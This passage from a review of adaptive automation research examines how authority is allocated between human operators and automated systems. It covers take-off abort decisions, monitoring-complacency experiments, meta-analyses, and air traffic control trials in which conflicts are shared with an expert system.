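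Whether workload is rising or falling may also matter. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Human–Automation Authority Allocation on Multitasking Performance under Workload Conditions*, carried out two experiments with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. In the first, with 23 people, they checked that changing the difficulty altered workload, and found that the tracking task was the most sensitive to these changes. In the second, 69 people worked under either human-led authority or authority shared with the automation, while the workload rose and fell. Shared authority gave better performance when workload was rising, while human-led authority gave better performance when it was falling, and left people less tired.

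Rouse's argument can explain why sharing helps as work piles up. For the other half of the result, Ge and colleagues report that shared authority led to conflicts and delayed people's return to the task. A simple design based on their findings would let the machine offer or take work readily but let the person decide when to take it back.

Conflicts over authority can be fatal. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing, then kept trying to land without properly cancelling it. The autopilot treated his push on the controls as a disturbance and corrected for it by pitching the aircraft up harder. He pushed harder in response, until the aircraft stalled and crashed. The pilot and autopilot could both act on the controls, with neither able to override the other. Giving either one clear priority might have prevented the crash.

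Designers can also have the machine suggest a change and leave the decision to the operator. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 military aviators a version of the battery in which they could switch on automation on their own initiative or when prompted. The aviators followed prompts more often when their workload was high, so people seem to respond to prompts at the times when Rouse expected them to be too busy to ask for automation.

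Aviators' continued use of the automation was more strongly associated with switching it on unprompted (coefficient of 0.309) than with following a prompt (0.193). This may be because people stick with their own decisions, or because they switch on automation unprompted mainly for tasks they intend to leave to it. Scores rose by about one point for every additional 10% of the time that aviators used the automation, but their workload felt no lower.

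### The Army's comparison of forced and voluntary handoffs

Vogl and colleagues used their adaptive version of the battery to test whether the machine should require permission before a change of control, and how fully it should explain its reasons. Twenty-four Army aviators, averaging about 2,590 flying hours, each completed four ten-minute sessions.

In two sessions, the handoffs were forced, so the software moved tasks without asking and the aviators could not override it. In the other two, the handoffs were voluntary. The software changed the colour of a switch to suggest a move, and the aviator decided. One session of each kind used a "transparent" display, which included a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds, and gave aviators some influence over how the system made its decisions. The other used an "opaque" display, which hid the panel. The researchers set the automation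 to score about 80% on most tasks, similar to a novice or slightly better.

| Average result | Forced, panel hidden | Voluntary, panel hidden | Forced, panel shown | Voluntary, panel shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Viewing time spent on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |
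| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for monitoring warning lights | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Workload as aviators rated it (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Voluntary handoffs had clear benefits over forced ones. Comprehension averaged about 0.84 compared with 0.64, and the radio score was 69 compared with 44. One comprehension question asked which tasks had recently been automated, which was easier to remember for people who had pressed the switch themselves. The result is therefore less surprising, but it is still useful because operators need to know which tasks are theirs.

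Vogl and colleagues also conclude that voluntary handoffs improved the calibration of trust, meaning how well people's trust matches what the automation can do. The evidence for this is weaker. A combined test of all the trust measures was significant (p = .002), but the aviators' own ratings of trust did not differ significantly. The only individual measure that differed significantly was how much they looked at the fuel task while it was automated, which averaged 13% of viewing time with voluntary handoffs and 26% with forced ones. The researchers treated less looking as a sign of more trust, but with automation no better than a competent novice, it could as easily be a sign of complacency. The experiment also kept reliability constant, so it could not show whether trust rose and fell with reliability, as calibrated trust should.

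Their other main conclusion, based on a combined test of ten measures (p = .002), is that the transparent display increased workload. They say it made multitasking less efficient and monitoring of the lights worse, but their published averages for both were better with the panel than without it. The aviators also rated their workload about the same either way. They also say that hiding the panel improved anticipation, although the averages were 0.29 with the panel hidden and 0.63 with it shown. The researchers reversed the sign of several scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. A sign error could explain the contradiction over multitasking and monitoring, but not the one over anticipation, because they did not reverse that score. Until they resolve these discrepancies, the study is a poor reason to hide a system's workings from its operators.

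The researchers recommend voluntary handoffs as the default, with forced ones only for emergencies such as an imminent collision.

### When there is no time to ask

Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, argues for giving machines authority in such emergencies. He rejects the principle, common in aviation, that a human must always have the final say. Pilots are warned about 20 to 30 seconds before a collision with terrain and 15 to 35 seconds before one with another aircraft, and they should respond to the aircraft warning within five seconds. A car driver may get only a few seconds' warning and, unlike a pilot, may have had no training for the situation.

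Even a prompt response can be incomplete. In the Cali accident, the pilot reacted immediately to the "pull up" alarm by raising the nose and applying full thrust. But he forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that increase drag, which he had extended earlier to descend faster. Inagaki believes that an automatic mechanism to retract them could have prevented the crash. Hardly any pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together, so the mechanism would have helped the pilot do what he was already trying to do.

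His most detailed example is an engine failure during take-off. Before each flight, the crew work out a decision speed called V1. If an engine fails below V1, they should stop, and if it fails at or above V1, they should take off and make an emergency landing. Close to V1, a pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide, and pull back the throttles.

Two seconds matter because the aircraft is moving fast and still accelerating. Suppose, for example, that it is travelling at 75 metres per second, just below V1, and accelerating at 1.5 metres per second squared. If the pilot hesitates for two seconds before braking, the aircraft travels another 153 metres and reaches 78 metres per second. If it then decelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the extra speed adds another 77 metres to its stopping distance. It therefore stops about 230 metres further along the runway,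 or runs off the end if the runway is too short.

A computer can act without hesitating, but it will also stop the aircraft for a false alert that a pilot might have recognised. Inagaki compared the expected losses in a mathematical model, and a simplified version conveys the idea:

expected harm if the computer decides = (1 − p) × U

expected harm if the pilot decides = p × h × L

Here p is the probability that an alert is true, U is the harm of stopping unnecessarily, h is the probability that the pilot hesitates after a true alert, and L is the harm of stopping late. The formulas assume that pilots recognise every false alert. The table uses a U of 10 and an h of 1 in 10. All the numbers are invented.

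| Situation | Alerts that are true | Harm of stopping late | Expected harm, computer decides | Expected harm, pilot decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 95% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Just below V1 | 95% | 100 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Just below V1, poor sensor | 50% | 100 | 5 | 5 |

At low speed there is plenty of runway left, so hesitation does little harm and the pilot's judgement is worth waiting for. Near V1 the computer does far better, provided that its alerts are usually true. Inagaki likewise concluded from his full model that the pilot should decide far below V1, and that the computer should decide just before V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances.

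A better display could also reduce hesitation. The message "engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki suggested displaying "go" or "abort" instead. In an experiment with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

Even when the machine is allowed to act, the designer must decide how much it should consult the operator. In a computer simulation of a ruptured tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) compared three levels of automation. The operators finished soonest, on average, when the machine gave them a limited time to veto each action, but they had the lowest workload when it acted first and informed them afterwards. To choose between these two levels, a designer therefore has to know whether delay or workload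 is the bigger danger.

A machine that acts first may also startle the operator. To prevent this, Inagaki and his colleagues added level 6.5 to Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the machine announces what it is about to do and then does it without waiting for a veto. Inagaki also suggests that operators should approve such life-saving actions in advance. They would then have time to think before consenting, which partly answers the objection that they would be responsible for something they could not stop.

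A mid-air collision over southern Germany in 2002 illustrates the danger of giving people final authority. The two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems coordinated with each other, instructing one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. If both systems had been able to carry out their own instructions, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. But these systems sometimes command unnecessary manoeuvres. Pilots may disregard advice they are certain is wrong, and giving the systems full authority would remove that safeguard.

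Inagaki's argument is strongest for events that sensors can identify reliably and that leave only seconds to act. It gives much less support to a machine that takes over the radio because a pilot's heart rate has risen. In that case there is usually time to ask the pilot, the estimate of the pilot's state is less certain, and an unnecessary change can leave the pilot unsure who is doing what.

His argument applies better to drivers moving into an occupied lane. In *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, Itoh and Inagaki (2012) used a driving simulator to compare three ways to help these drivers. When a driver began to steer towards a vehicle in the blind spot, the car sounded a warning, made the steering wheel harder to turn, or cancelled the driver's steering. Cancelling the steering prevented collisions more effectively than stiffening the wheel,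 and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two systems.

Their acceptance is notable because, according to O'Hara and Higgins, Inagaki and Sheridan suggested in the same year that people would more readily accept a machine that does what they have failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want. Drivers may not mind being stopped from steering into a car they haven't seen, because they don't want to hit it. They might be less willing to accept a system that cancelled their steering when the next lane was empty, or when they were swerving to avoid something worse.

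## Does adaptive automation improve monitoring and performance?

Adaptive automation is worth building only if moving work between person and machine helps, no matter how good the trigger is. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested adaptive allocation as a remedy for complacency. They had people briefly take over an automated task, returned it to the computer, and then counted how many of the computer's failures people caught.

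### Ten minutes by hand

The set-up resembled that of the 1993 complacency experiment, with a computer monitoring the engine gauges and missing some faults, but this experiment ran for three 30-minute sessions. The "model-based" group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, because the researchers' model predicted that people would be monitoring poorly by then. Participants in the "performance-based" group did so only if they had been catching too few of the computer's failures. For everyone else, the computer monitored the gauges throughout.

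According to Parasuraman and colleagues, people in the performance-based group took over the gauges by hand if they monitored poorly, and the computer then resumed the task. O'Hara and Higgins instead report that everyone in the group took over, and that the computer took the gauges back only from people who did badly by hand. On that account, the best performers would never have gone back to monitoring a computer, so the experiment could not have shown whether they had become better at it.

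*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993) collects papers for the US Navy. Two of them give figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighteen non-pilots took part, or six per group if the three groups were equal in size. During the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught about 35% of the computer's failures. In the ten minutes after the two adaptive groups had a period of manual control, they caught an average of 60%, compared with roughly 30% for the group that never took over. The gap narrowed over the next half hour.

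People in the performance-based group had to take over if they had caught fewer than 57% of the failures. The average was 35%, so most of them probably had to. The two adaptive groups therefore had much the same treatment, and their similar results are weak evidence about which way of deciding when people take over is better.

The Navy researchers also tested experienced pilots, and those who took over the gauges for ten minutes caught more failures afterwards than those who did not. In another experiment, non-pilots took over twice, in the middle of the second and third sessions, and their detection improved after each spell. The researchers suggested that repeated spells might prevent poor monitoring indefinitely, but two spells are weak evidence for that.

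Everyone in the model-based group took over at the same time, whatever they were doing. O'Hara and Higgins do not count such schedules as adaptive automation, because nothing about the operator or the plant triggers the change. By their definition, the result mainly supports Bainbridge's 1983 suggestion of giving people regular turns at a task, which a manager can schedule without sensors.

It is also unclear why the spell of manual control helped. People may have regained the habit of looking at the gauges. They may have learned how common faults were, because when working by hand they had to deal with every fault, not only those the computer missed. Or any break in the routine may have helped. A comparison group that rested for ten minutes, or took over a different task, would have helped to separate these explanations.

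### A replication that found no effect

In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) repeated the period of manual control with 60 participants, and also set out to compare the original task battery with a newer version and cathode-ray screens with flat ones. Four groups, each using a different combination of software and screen, took over the gauges halfway through. A fifth group used the original software on a cathode-ray screen and never took over.

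The manual spell had no significant effect. The software did, as people's monitoring differed significantly between the two versions.

Only one of the four groups used the same equipment as the fifth, so the cleanest comparison had perhaps a dozen people per group. A sample that small could miss a moderate effect, but the groups were about twice the size of the original ones. If ten minutes of doing the task by hand doubled detection, Stader and colleagues had a better chance of seeing it than the original researchers. The true effect is probably either smaller than the 1993 figures suggest or dependent on details such as how easily people can see a pointer move.

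### Does the manual spell pay for itself?

Even if a period of manual control improves later monitoring, people miss faults while they are doing the task themselves. In the 1993 experiment, they missed nearly 30%. The table below combines that figure with the assumption that ten minutes of manual control raises people's detection of the faults the machine misses from 30% to 60%. It also relies on the generous assumption that this improvement does not fade.

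| Faults the machine catches | Unhandled before the spell | Unhandled during it | Unhandled after it | Time needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 31% | 30% | 18% | None |
| 87.5% | 8.8% | 30% | 5% | About 57 minutes |
| 99% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.4% | About 16 hours |

With the least reliable machine, a spell of manual control helps from the start. With the moderately reliable one, the benefit takes almost an hour to make up for the extra faults people missed while working by hand, and in the experiment it was already shrinking within 40 minutes. With a machine as reliable as a cockpit or a nuclear plant would need, a manual spell does more harm than good in ordinary operation.

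It could still be worthwhile as preparation for a complete breakdown. If someone catches 60% of faults instead of 30%, the share left unhandled after a breakdown falls from 70% to 40%. Whether that outweighs the drawbacks depends on how likely a breakdown is in the short time before the benefit wears off.

Designers could prevent most of the missed faults during manual periods by letting the computer keep monitoring and alert the person only if they have not responded after a few seconds. Fitts and his colleagues proposed this reversal of roles in 1951. If the person misses 30% of faults and the computer independently misses 12.5%, together they will miss less than 4%, which is better than either arrangement in which the computer goes first. The person might learn to wait for the computer's alert, but would at least be doing the task.

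### What a fair test needs

Most later studies measured people's overall performance, and many made the wrong comparison by testing adaptive automation against no automation. O'Hara and Higgins repeatedly point out that the group with adaptive help may do better simply because it has help.

In Wilson and Russell (2007), participants controlled four simulated drones and chose targets to bomb according to set rules. A computer estimated each person's state from brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements. When the estimate crossed a threshold, the system slowed the targets down and put messages about the drones' condition somewhere easier to reach. Performance improved by 50%. But slower targets would make the task easier for anyone at any time, so the result does not show that using the bodily signals helped.

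A driving experiment by Dijksterhuis and others (2012) compared an adaptive system that alerted drivers who were leaving their lane with a system that only displayed their position in it. Drivers kept to the lane better with the adaptive system, perhaps because an alert is harder to overlook than a display.

A fair test therefore needs to compare the adaptive group with a group that has fixed automation, which gets the same kind of help all the time, and with a yoked group. Each member of the yoked group is paired with someone in the adaptive group and gets the same help at the same moments, regardless of their own state. If the adaptive group does better than the fixed group, changing the division of work is useful. If it also does better than the yoked group, the timing of the changes matters too.

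If automation steps in after poor performance, comparing people's performance before and after it steps in is not a reliable test of whether it helped. They were doing unusually badly at that point and would probably have improved anyway.

### Comparisons with fixed automation

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had students supervise several unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles on a simulated reconnaissance mission. A computer aid for recognising targets was either off, always on, or on only when a student noticed too few changes on a map. The students noticed more changes when the aid came on only as needed than when it was always on, although they had less help in total.

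O'Hara and Higgins describe four other studies of unmanned vehicles that included a group with fixed automation. In two studies by Gloria Calhoun and her colleagues (2011 and 2012), participants analysed images while monitoring several drones, and the system gave them more automation when their scores fell and less when they rose. Cosenzo and others (2010) and de Visser and Parasuraman (2011) adjusted the automation to the workload instead, measured by the number of targets or vehicles.

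| Adaptive compared with fixed automation | Task performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser | Better at noticing changes | No significant difference | Lower |
| Calhoun and others (2011) | Better at analysing images, mixed on other tasks | Rated higher | Rated lower |
| Calhoun and others (2012) | Faster and more accurate | No significant difference | No significant difference |
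| Cosenzo and others | Better at detecting threats, no difference for changes | No difference | No significant difference |
| De Visser and Parasuraman | No difference in detection | Better | Lower |

In all five studies, adaptive automation was better than fixed automation on at least one measure and significantly worse on none. This is fairly good evidence that adaptive automation can help people who supervise several vehicles at once. However, the studies are not fully independent, because the first, fourth and fifth share authors, as do Calhoun's two. None of the five had a yoked group, so the benefit could have come from varying the amount of help, regardless of when it varied.

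David Kaber and Mica Endsley (2004) compared changing levels of automation with manual control and full automation. Students had to eliminate moving targets while doing a secondary monitoring task. How well they handled the targets depended mostly on the level of automation, and low levels worked best. Changing the level over time mainly affected their workload and their performance on the monitoring task. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, suggests that the changes freed people at useful moments to notice events they would otherwise have missed. But Kaber and Endsley changed the level on a schedule, so the changes could have come at useful moments only by chance.

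### Does the timing matter?

O'Hara and Higgins report one study with a yoked group and credit it to "Sebok et al. (2003)", but their reference list doesn't include that work. The design matches the one in Prinzel's 1998 dissertation at Old Dominion University, *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*.

Prinzel randomly assigned 36 people to three groups. In the adaptive group, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control according to the participant's electrical brain activity. Each person in the yoked group had the same sequence of switches as someone in the adaptive group, and the third group had a random sequence. O'Hara and Higgins report that the adaptive group tracked better than the other two and rated its workload lower.

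This is stronger evidence for the value of a trigger than any comparison with manual control, because all three groups had automation that switched on and off. However, the groups probably had only 12 people each, and tracking is an unusually easy task to resume.

Comparison with a yoked group can also make adaptive automation look better than it is, because yoked participants sometimes get the task back when they are busiest, which may leave them worse off than if the allocation had never changed. Prinzel's result therefore shows that well-timed switches are better than badly timed ones, but not that they are better than leaving the task permanently with the machine or the person. To settle that, a single experiment would need both a fixed group and a yoked group, and none of the studies above had both.

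### What switching costs

Switching automation on or off can itself disrupt the operator. Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi (2007; also reviewed by O'Hara and Higgins) studied this with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling blocks to fit them together. The automation showed where the current block would land. In some trials it switched on or off partway through, and both kinds of switch disrupted the players' mental rotation of the blocks. On the hardest level, players did better when the help appeared than when it disappeared, and on the easiest level the reverse was true. These switches also followed a schedule, so a trigger timed to quieter moments might have caused less disruption.

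Reinerman-Jones and others (2011) had students look for threats and changes while operating a simulated ground vehicle. More automation helped the students whether they were busy or not, but switching between levels of automation made their performance worse when they were very busy. The researchers thought the switches distracted students who already had too much to do. If so, increasing automation only once an operator is overloaded will add a distraction when the operator is least able to handle it, so the switch should come before the workload peaks, if possible.

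The experiments in the Navy volume give some idea of how much the frequency of switching matters. In one, 24 non-pilots did every task by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for the next ten, and then did everything by hand for another ten. Automating a task improved performance on the others, and when people took it back, their scores were 3.75% better than before, perhaps because they had had more practice.

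In another experiment, automation took over tracking for only two minutes at a time. Each 20-minute session had between 3 and 10 switches, and a preliminary analysis found that people did worse when there were more switches. In half of the sessions, participants chose when to switch, so those who were struggling may have asked for help more often. In the other half, the computer copied another participant's pattern, which avoids that problem.

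Both results could be right. Suppose each switch disrupts a person's work for 15 seconds. Two switches in half an hour would then disrupt less than 2% of that person's working time, which an experiment with 24 people would be unlikely to detect. Ten switches in 20 minutes would disrupt 12.5%. If the task takes longer to resume, as air traffic control does, even two switches could harm performance substantially.

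### Help with the wrong thing

An adaptive system can correctly detect that someone is overloaded and still offer the wrong help. Taylor and others (2013) had students drive a simulated ground vehicle, look for threats, and notice changes on a map. Adaptive automation worked better than fixed automation when it helped with the kind of mental demand the tasks imposed. When it helped with a different kind, it was much less effective and sometimes increased the students' workload.

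The researchers attributed the extra workload to distraction. A driver who is struggling to steer gains little from software that updates the map, but still has to notice that the software has started. A single score for overall workload can't prevent this because it doesn't identify which demand is causing the trouble. The Army software described earlier comes closer to solving this because it determines which task to take over.

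This may explain some of the inconsistent results in the field. O'Hara and Higgins suspect that it does, but only Taylor's study tested the idea directly.

### The verdict of the 2020 review

O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improves task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. Their evidence on understanding comes partly from a 2003 study by Ryser, in which trainees ran a simulated chemical plant. Those who had practised with several levels of automation understood its role better than those who had trained mainly with high automation or mainly by hand. But the levels changed only between trials, so the study is better evidence for varied training than for adaptive automation.

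They found mixed results for situation awareness and complained that many studies did not specify what they measured. An operator can know the state of the plant without knowing what the automation is doing, or the reverse.

They also wrote that adaptive automation is likely to mean less workload than manual control but more than fixed automation. The claim about fixed automation does not fit the studies they describe. In the table above, five comparisons are with fixed automation, and workload was lower with adaptive automation in three and not significantly different in the other two. In a sixth study, by Li and others (2013), students moving a simulated robot arm performed better and had less workload when both their commands and their performance could change the level of automation than when the level was fixed. Taylor's mismatched help did raise workload, which is a reason to choose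 the help carefully, but it does not show that adaptive automation generally raises workload.

In their review, O'Hara and Higgins had much less evidence for their conclusion that adaptive automation helps operators recognise failures and recover from them. They found only one study that specifically tested this, the 1996 experiment on the gauges. They did not count the 2013 replication, which would have weakened their case. They also left out two experiments by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reported in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, in which participants had to detect an automated system's failures while a separate tracking task switched between manual and automatic control.

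After detecting a failure, operators must also recover from it. The participants in the 1996 study had to notice a faulty gauge that the computer had missed, but they did not have to work out what had gone wrong or run the system by hand afterwards, which Bainbridge feared operators would be unable to do. The review contains no direct evidence that adaptive automation helps with this kind of recovery.

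### The 2025 meta-analysis

Johnson combined the results of 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025. She found 280 records and read about 50 articles in full. Each study had to compare people using automation that could change during the task with people using fixed automation or none.

She expressed each result as Hedges' g, a measure that puts different kinds of scores on the same scale:

g = J × (A − C) ÷ S

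A is the average score with adaptive automation, C is the average score in the comparison group, and S is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters mainly for small groups. A positive g means that adaptive automation was better, which for workload means that people had a lower workload.

The last column of the table converts each average into the chance that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation does better than a randomly chosen person without it. This calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve and vary equally in both groups. If adaptive automation made no difference, the chance would be 50%.

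| Outcome | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Chance of doing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 60% |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 58% |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 64% |
| Trust | 0.40 | Wider than the others | 61% |

These benefits are useful but modest. Johnson calls the effect on workload large, although researchers usually call a g of 0.5 medium. For safety, the interval almost reaches zero. The safety category also includes measures of situation awareness, so it does not show separately how well people coped when the automation failed.

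The biggest weakness is that the averages mix comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual control. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of the studies compared adaptive automation with no automation and found a g of 0.6, while the other half compared it with fixed automation and found 0.1. The average would be 0.35, the figure Johnson reports for task performance, but a designer would gain very little by choosing adaptive over fixed automation. The averages also include adaptable systems, so they do not isolate the effect of letting the machine decide.

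Readers can't easily check how serious this is, because Johnson does not list the 35 studies. She describes standard statistics for how much the results varied between studies but does not report their values. Two of the studies she cites on workload are missing from her references. She also reports that systems triggered by the operator's state gave the strongest benefits and those triggered by performance the weakest, but gives no figures for either.

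Her search started from the year 2000, so it left out both the 1996 experiment and Prinzel's dissertation. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't add to the evidence for a period of manual control in itself, but it is largely independent of that evidence.

Johnson found almost no evidence on whether adaptive automation preserves skill. None of the 35 studies measured it over the long term, and only two tested how well people did the work by hand after using the automation. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation. The other found a slight decline after adaptive automation, possibly because the machine had handled the most important parts of the work. A system that takes over whenever the work becomes difficult will leave its operators practising mainly the easy parts. Bainbridge's argument for regular practice may still be right, but these studies give designers no reason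 to assume that an adaptive system will provide enough of it.

### From students to operators

Most participants in this research were students or other volunteers with at most a few hours of training. They worked alone at desktop simulations with simple displays. O'Hara and Higgins, writing for nuclear regulators, contrast these participants with licensed nuclear operators, who work in crews, use far more complicated control rooms and can call on engineers and maintenance staff. They consider the studies useful for developing ideas, but say researchers should then test those ideas with professionals in realistic conditions.

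The Navy's pilots caught about 70% of faults when working by hand and about 55% of the faults the computer missed, a drop of 15 percentage points. Non-pilot volunteers doing the same task in the 1993 experiment dropped from about 70% to 33%. Automation made both groups less watchful, but the volunteers' results overstated the size of the effect for pilots. If a spell of manual control only restored normal alertness, the pilots would gain at most 15 points from it, compared with about 37 for the volunteers.

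That comparison included only eight pilots, and the simplified simulation was probably as new to them as to anyone else. In their own aircraft they would have better habits for checking instruments, but years of experience would also have taught them that the automation rarely fails.

Volunteers are probably more useful for studying the drawbacks of switching, because the disruption of losing one's place in a task depends little on professional knowledge. Still, an expert may resume the work faster, or may have more to remember.

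Even with expert participants, the short duration of the benefit would be a problem. The benefit of ten minutes of manual control had begun to fade within 40 minutes, but an operator's shift lasts many hours. One ten-minute period per shift would leave most of the shift uncovered. One every hour would have operators doing the job by hand for a sixth of the time, and people also miss faults when they work by hand.

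## What happened when air traffic control work was allocated dynamically?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested dynamic allocation on professional air traffic controllers and volunteers. Much of this work took place at the University of Valenciennes in northern France, where Debernard began studying the problem in 1988. Hoc and Debernard drew on this work in their 2002 paper.

Two controllers manage each sector of French airspace. The planning controller coordinates with neighbouring sectors and looks for conflicts among aircraft about to enter the sector. The radar controller watches the current traffic, talks to pilots and resolves conflicts. When a sector becomes too busy, managers split it in two, but they can't keep splitting sectors because smaller ones require more coordination and make conflicts harder to resolve. The Valenciennes researchers therefore wanted to have a computer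 resolve some of the conflicts.

### A computer that solved simple conflicts

*Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) describes the first experiment, which simulated the radar controller's job in an imaginary sector. The platform, SPECTRA, used an expert system called SAINTEX as its automation. SAINTEX could resolve only conflicts between two aircraft in level flight, which it did by turning one aside and later putting it back on course. The researchers called these conflicts shareable because either the controller or SAINTEX could handle them.

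The study compared two ways of sharing conflicts between the controller and SAINTEX. In explicit mode, every conflict started with the controller, who could pass a shareable one to SAINTEX and take it back later. In implicit mode, the computer estimated how demanding the controller's current tasks were. Whenever the estimate exceeded a set maximum, the computer gave SAINTEX the shareable conflict with the nearest deadline, and the controller could not reverse the decision.

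Nine qualified controllers each worked under three conditions: without help, in explicit mode and in implicit mode. The researchers intended the traffic, 40 to 50 aircraft an hour with about 20 conflicts, to be too much for one person. Eight of the nine rated their workload highest without help. Four had the lowest workload in implicit mode and four in explicit mode. Safety, measured as near misses per conflict, was better in both modes than without help, and seemed best in implicit mode.

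Safety also improved as SAINTEX handled a larger share of the conflicts, partly because this left controllers fewer chances to fail. Suppose a controller fails to resolve 4 conflicts out of 20. If SAINTEX takes 8 typical conflicts and resolves them all, the controller will fail on about 2.4 of the other 12, even if no less busy or more accurate than before. A fixed rule that gave SAINTEX every conflict it could solve might have worked as well as either mode, but the experiment did not test one.

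Another problem with the design was that everyone worked first without help, then in explicit mode and finally in implicit mode, as Lemoine Pacaux reports in her doctoral thesis, *Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes* (1998). She acknowledges that this order did not cancel out the effect of growing familiarity with the tools. The implicit mode may have done best partly because people had already practised with SAINTEX.

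But practice can't explain all the results. In the thesis, six civil aviation engineers with little experience of real control also went through the same sequence. They did better in explicit mode, where they could give SAINTEX more conflicts, than in implicit mode.

Each group preferred the mode in which it performed worse. The engineers liked implicit mode because they did not have to allocate conflicts themselves. The qualified controllers admitted this mode was more efficient but found it frustrating, because they could not take a conflict back even if they disagreed with SAINTEX's solution. Lemoine Pacaux notes that controllers are legally responsible for errors, so in implicit mode they were answerable for decisions they could not change.

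The rule for sharing conflicts also had a weakness. If a simple conflict appeared at a quiet moment, it went to the controller. If a harder one then appeared that only the controller could solve, the computer could not reassign the simple one, so the controller was overloaded even if SAINTEX was idle.

### Letting the planning controller decide

The second version of SPECTRA dealt with this using a planning program called PLAF, which predicted the traffic and worked out when the radar controller would have more work than time allowed. PLAF then tried to clear the overload by giving shareable conflicts to SAINTEX in advance.

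Suppose a simple conflict appears at 22:00 and a difficult one at 22:02. Both need an answer by 22:07, and each would take the radar controller four minutes, so the controller would need eight minutes but have only seven. Under the earlier rule, the controller would get the simple conflict at 22:00, when there was nothing else to do, and would then be late with the difficult one. PLAF would predict the second conflict and give the first to SAINTEX from the start.

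Three pairs of qualified controllers tested the system at the regional control centre in Reims. Each pair worked under three conditions: without help, in explicit mode, and in a new "assisted explicit" mode. In the new mode, PLAF proposed who should take each shareable conflict, and only the planning controller could overrule it. The researchers varied the order this time, so each condition came first, second and third for a different pair.

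According to Lemoine and colleagues, all the radar controllers preferred to have the planning controller allocate conflicts to SAINTEX, because the planning controller had more information, got it earlier, and perhaps had more time. Allocation was, in effect, already part of the planning controller's job. *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems* (Debernard, Guiost and colleagues, 2009) cites this experiment and Hoc and Lemoine's 1998 analysis, *Cognitive Evaluation of Human-Human and Human-Machine Cooperation Modes in Air Traffic Control*, as evidence that the tools made controllers' work better planned and less driven by events.

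Hoc and Debernard reported in 2002 that the assisted mode worked better than leaving the whole allocation to the controllers. But they also saw signs of complacency in the radar controllers, who had no say in the allocation. The radar controllers said they kept checking SAINTEX's actions, as they did with the automatic systems they already used. Both accounts could be true, because they trusted the planning controller and may have checked less than they thought when this colleague had approved the allocation.

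Three pairs of controllers are too few to settle this. Lemoine and colleagues do not describe any deliberate errors introduced into SAINTEX, so the experiment could not measure how often controllers missed its failures. Metzger and Parasuraman later measured this with controllers using a conflict-detection aid.

The controllers also doubted that SAINTEX would be useful in a real control room. Real traffic was lighter, so handing conflicts to a computer would leave them with too little to do. SAINTEX did not account for weather, military zones, aircraft breakdowns or how pilots behave, and its solutions required extra time and fuel.

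SAINTEX could solve only 6 of the conflicts in each test scenario, while another 30 needed a person. Lemoine and colleagues say that radar controllers left a third of the traffic to SAINTEX. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, because six conflicts between pairs would involve at most 12 of the roughly 60 aircraft.

### Why a machine that sees pairs can spoil a plan

Controllers often treat several aircraft as one problem, but SAINTEX divided the traffic into pairs. An example with three aircraft and invented times shows how this division can go wrong.

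Three aircraft are at the same height, each flying 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft B is heading north. Aircraft A will cross its path from the west, and aircraft C will do the same 40 miles further on. They must stay at least 8 miles apart, the distance SPECTRA used for aircraft in level flight. When two aircraft cross at right angles at the same speed, the closest they come to each other is

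distance = speed × time between their arrivals at the crossing ÷ √2

A two-minute gap keeps the aircraft about 11 miles apart, which is enough, while a one-minute gap leaves less than 6 miles. The controller plans to delay B by two minutes with a short detour so that it passes behind the other two. The machine detects only the conflict between A and B and delays A instead.

| Action | A and B reach the first crossing at | B and C reach the second crossing at | Remaining conflict |
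|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22:10 and 22:10 | 22:15 and 22:15 | A with B, and B with C |
| Controller delays B | 22:10 and 22:12 | 22:17 and 22:15 | None |
| Machine delays A | 22:12 and 22:10 | 22:15 and 22:15 | B with C |
| Both | 22:12 and 22:12 | 22:17 and 22:15 | A with B |
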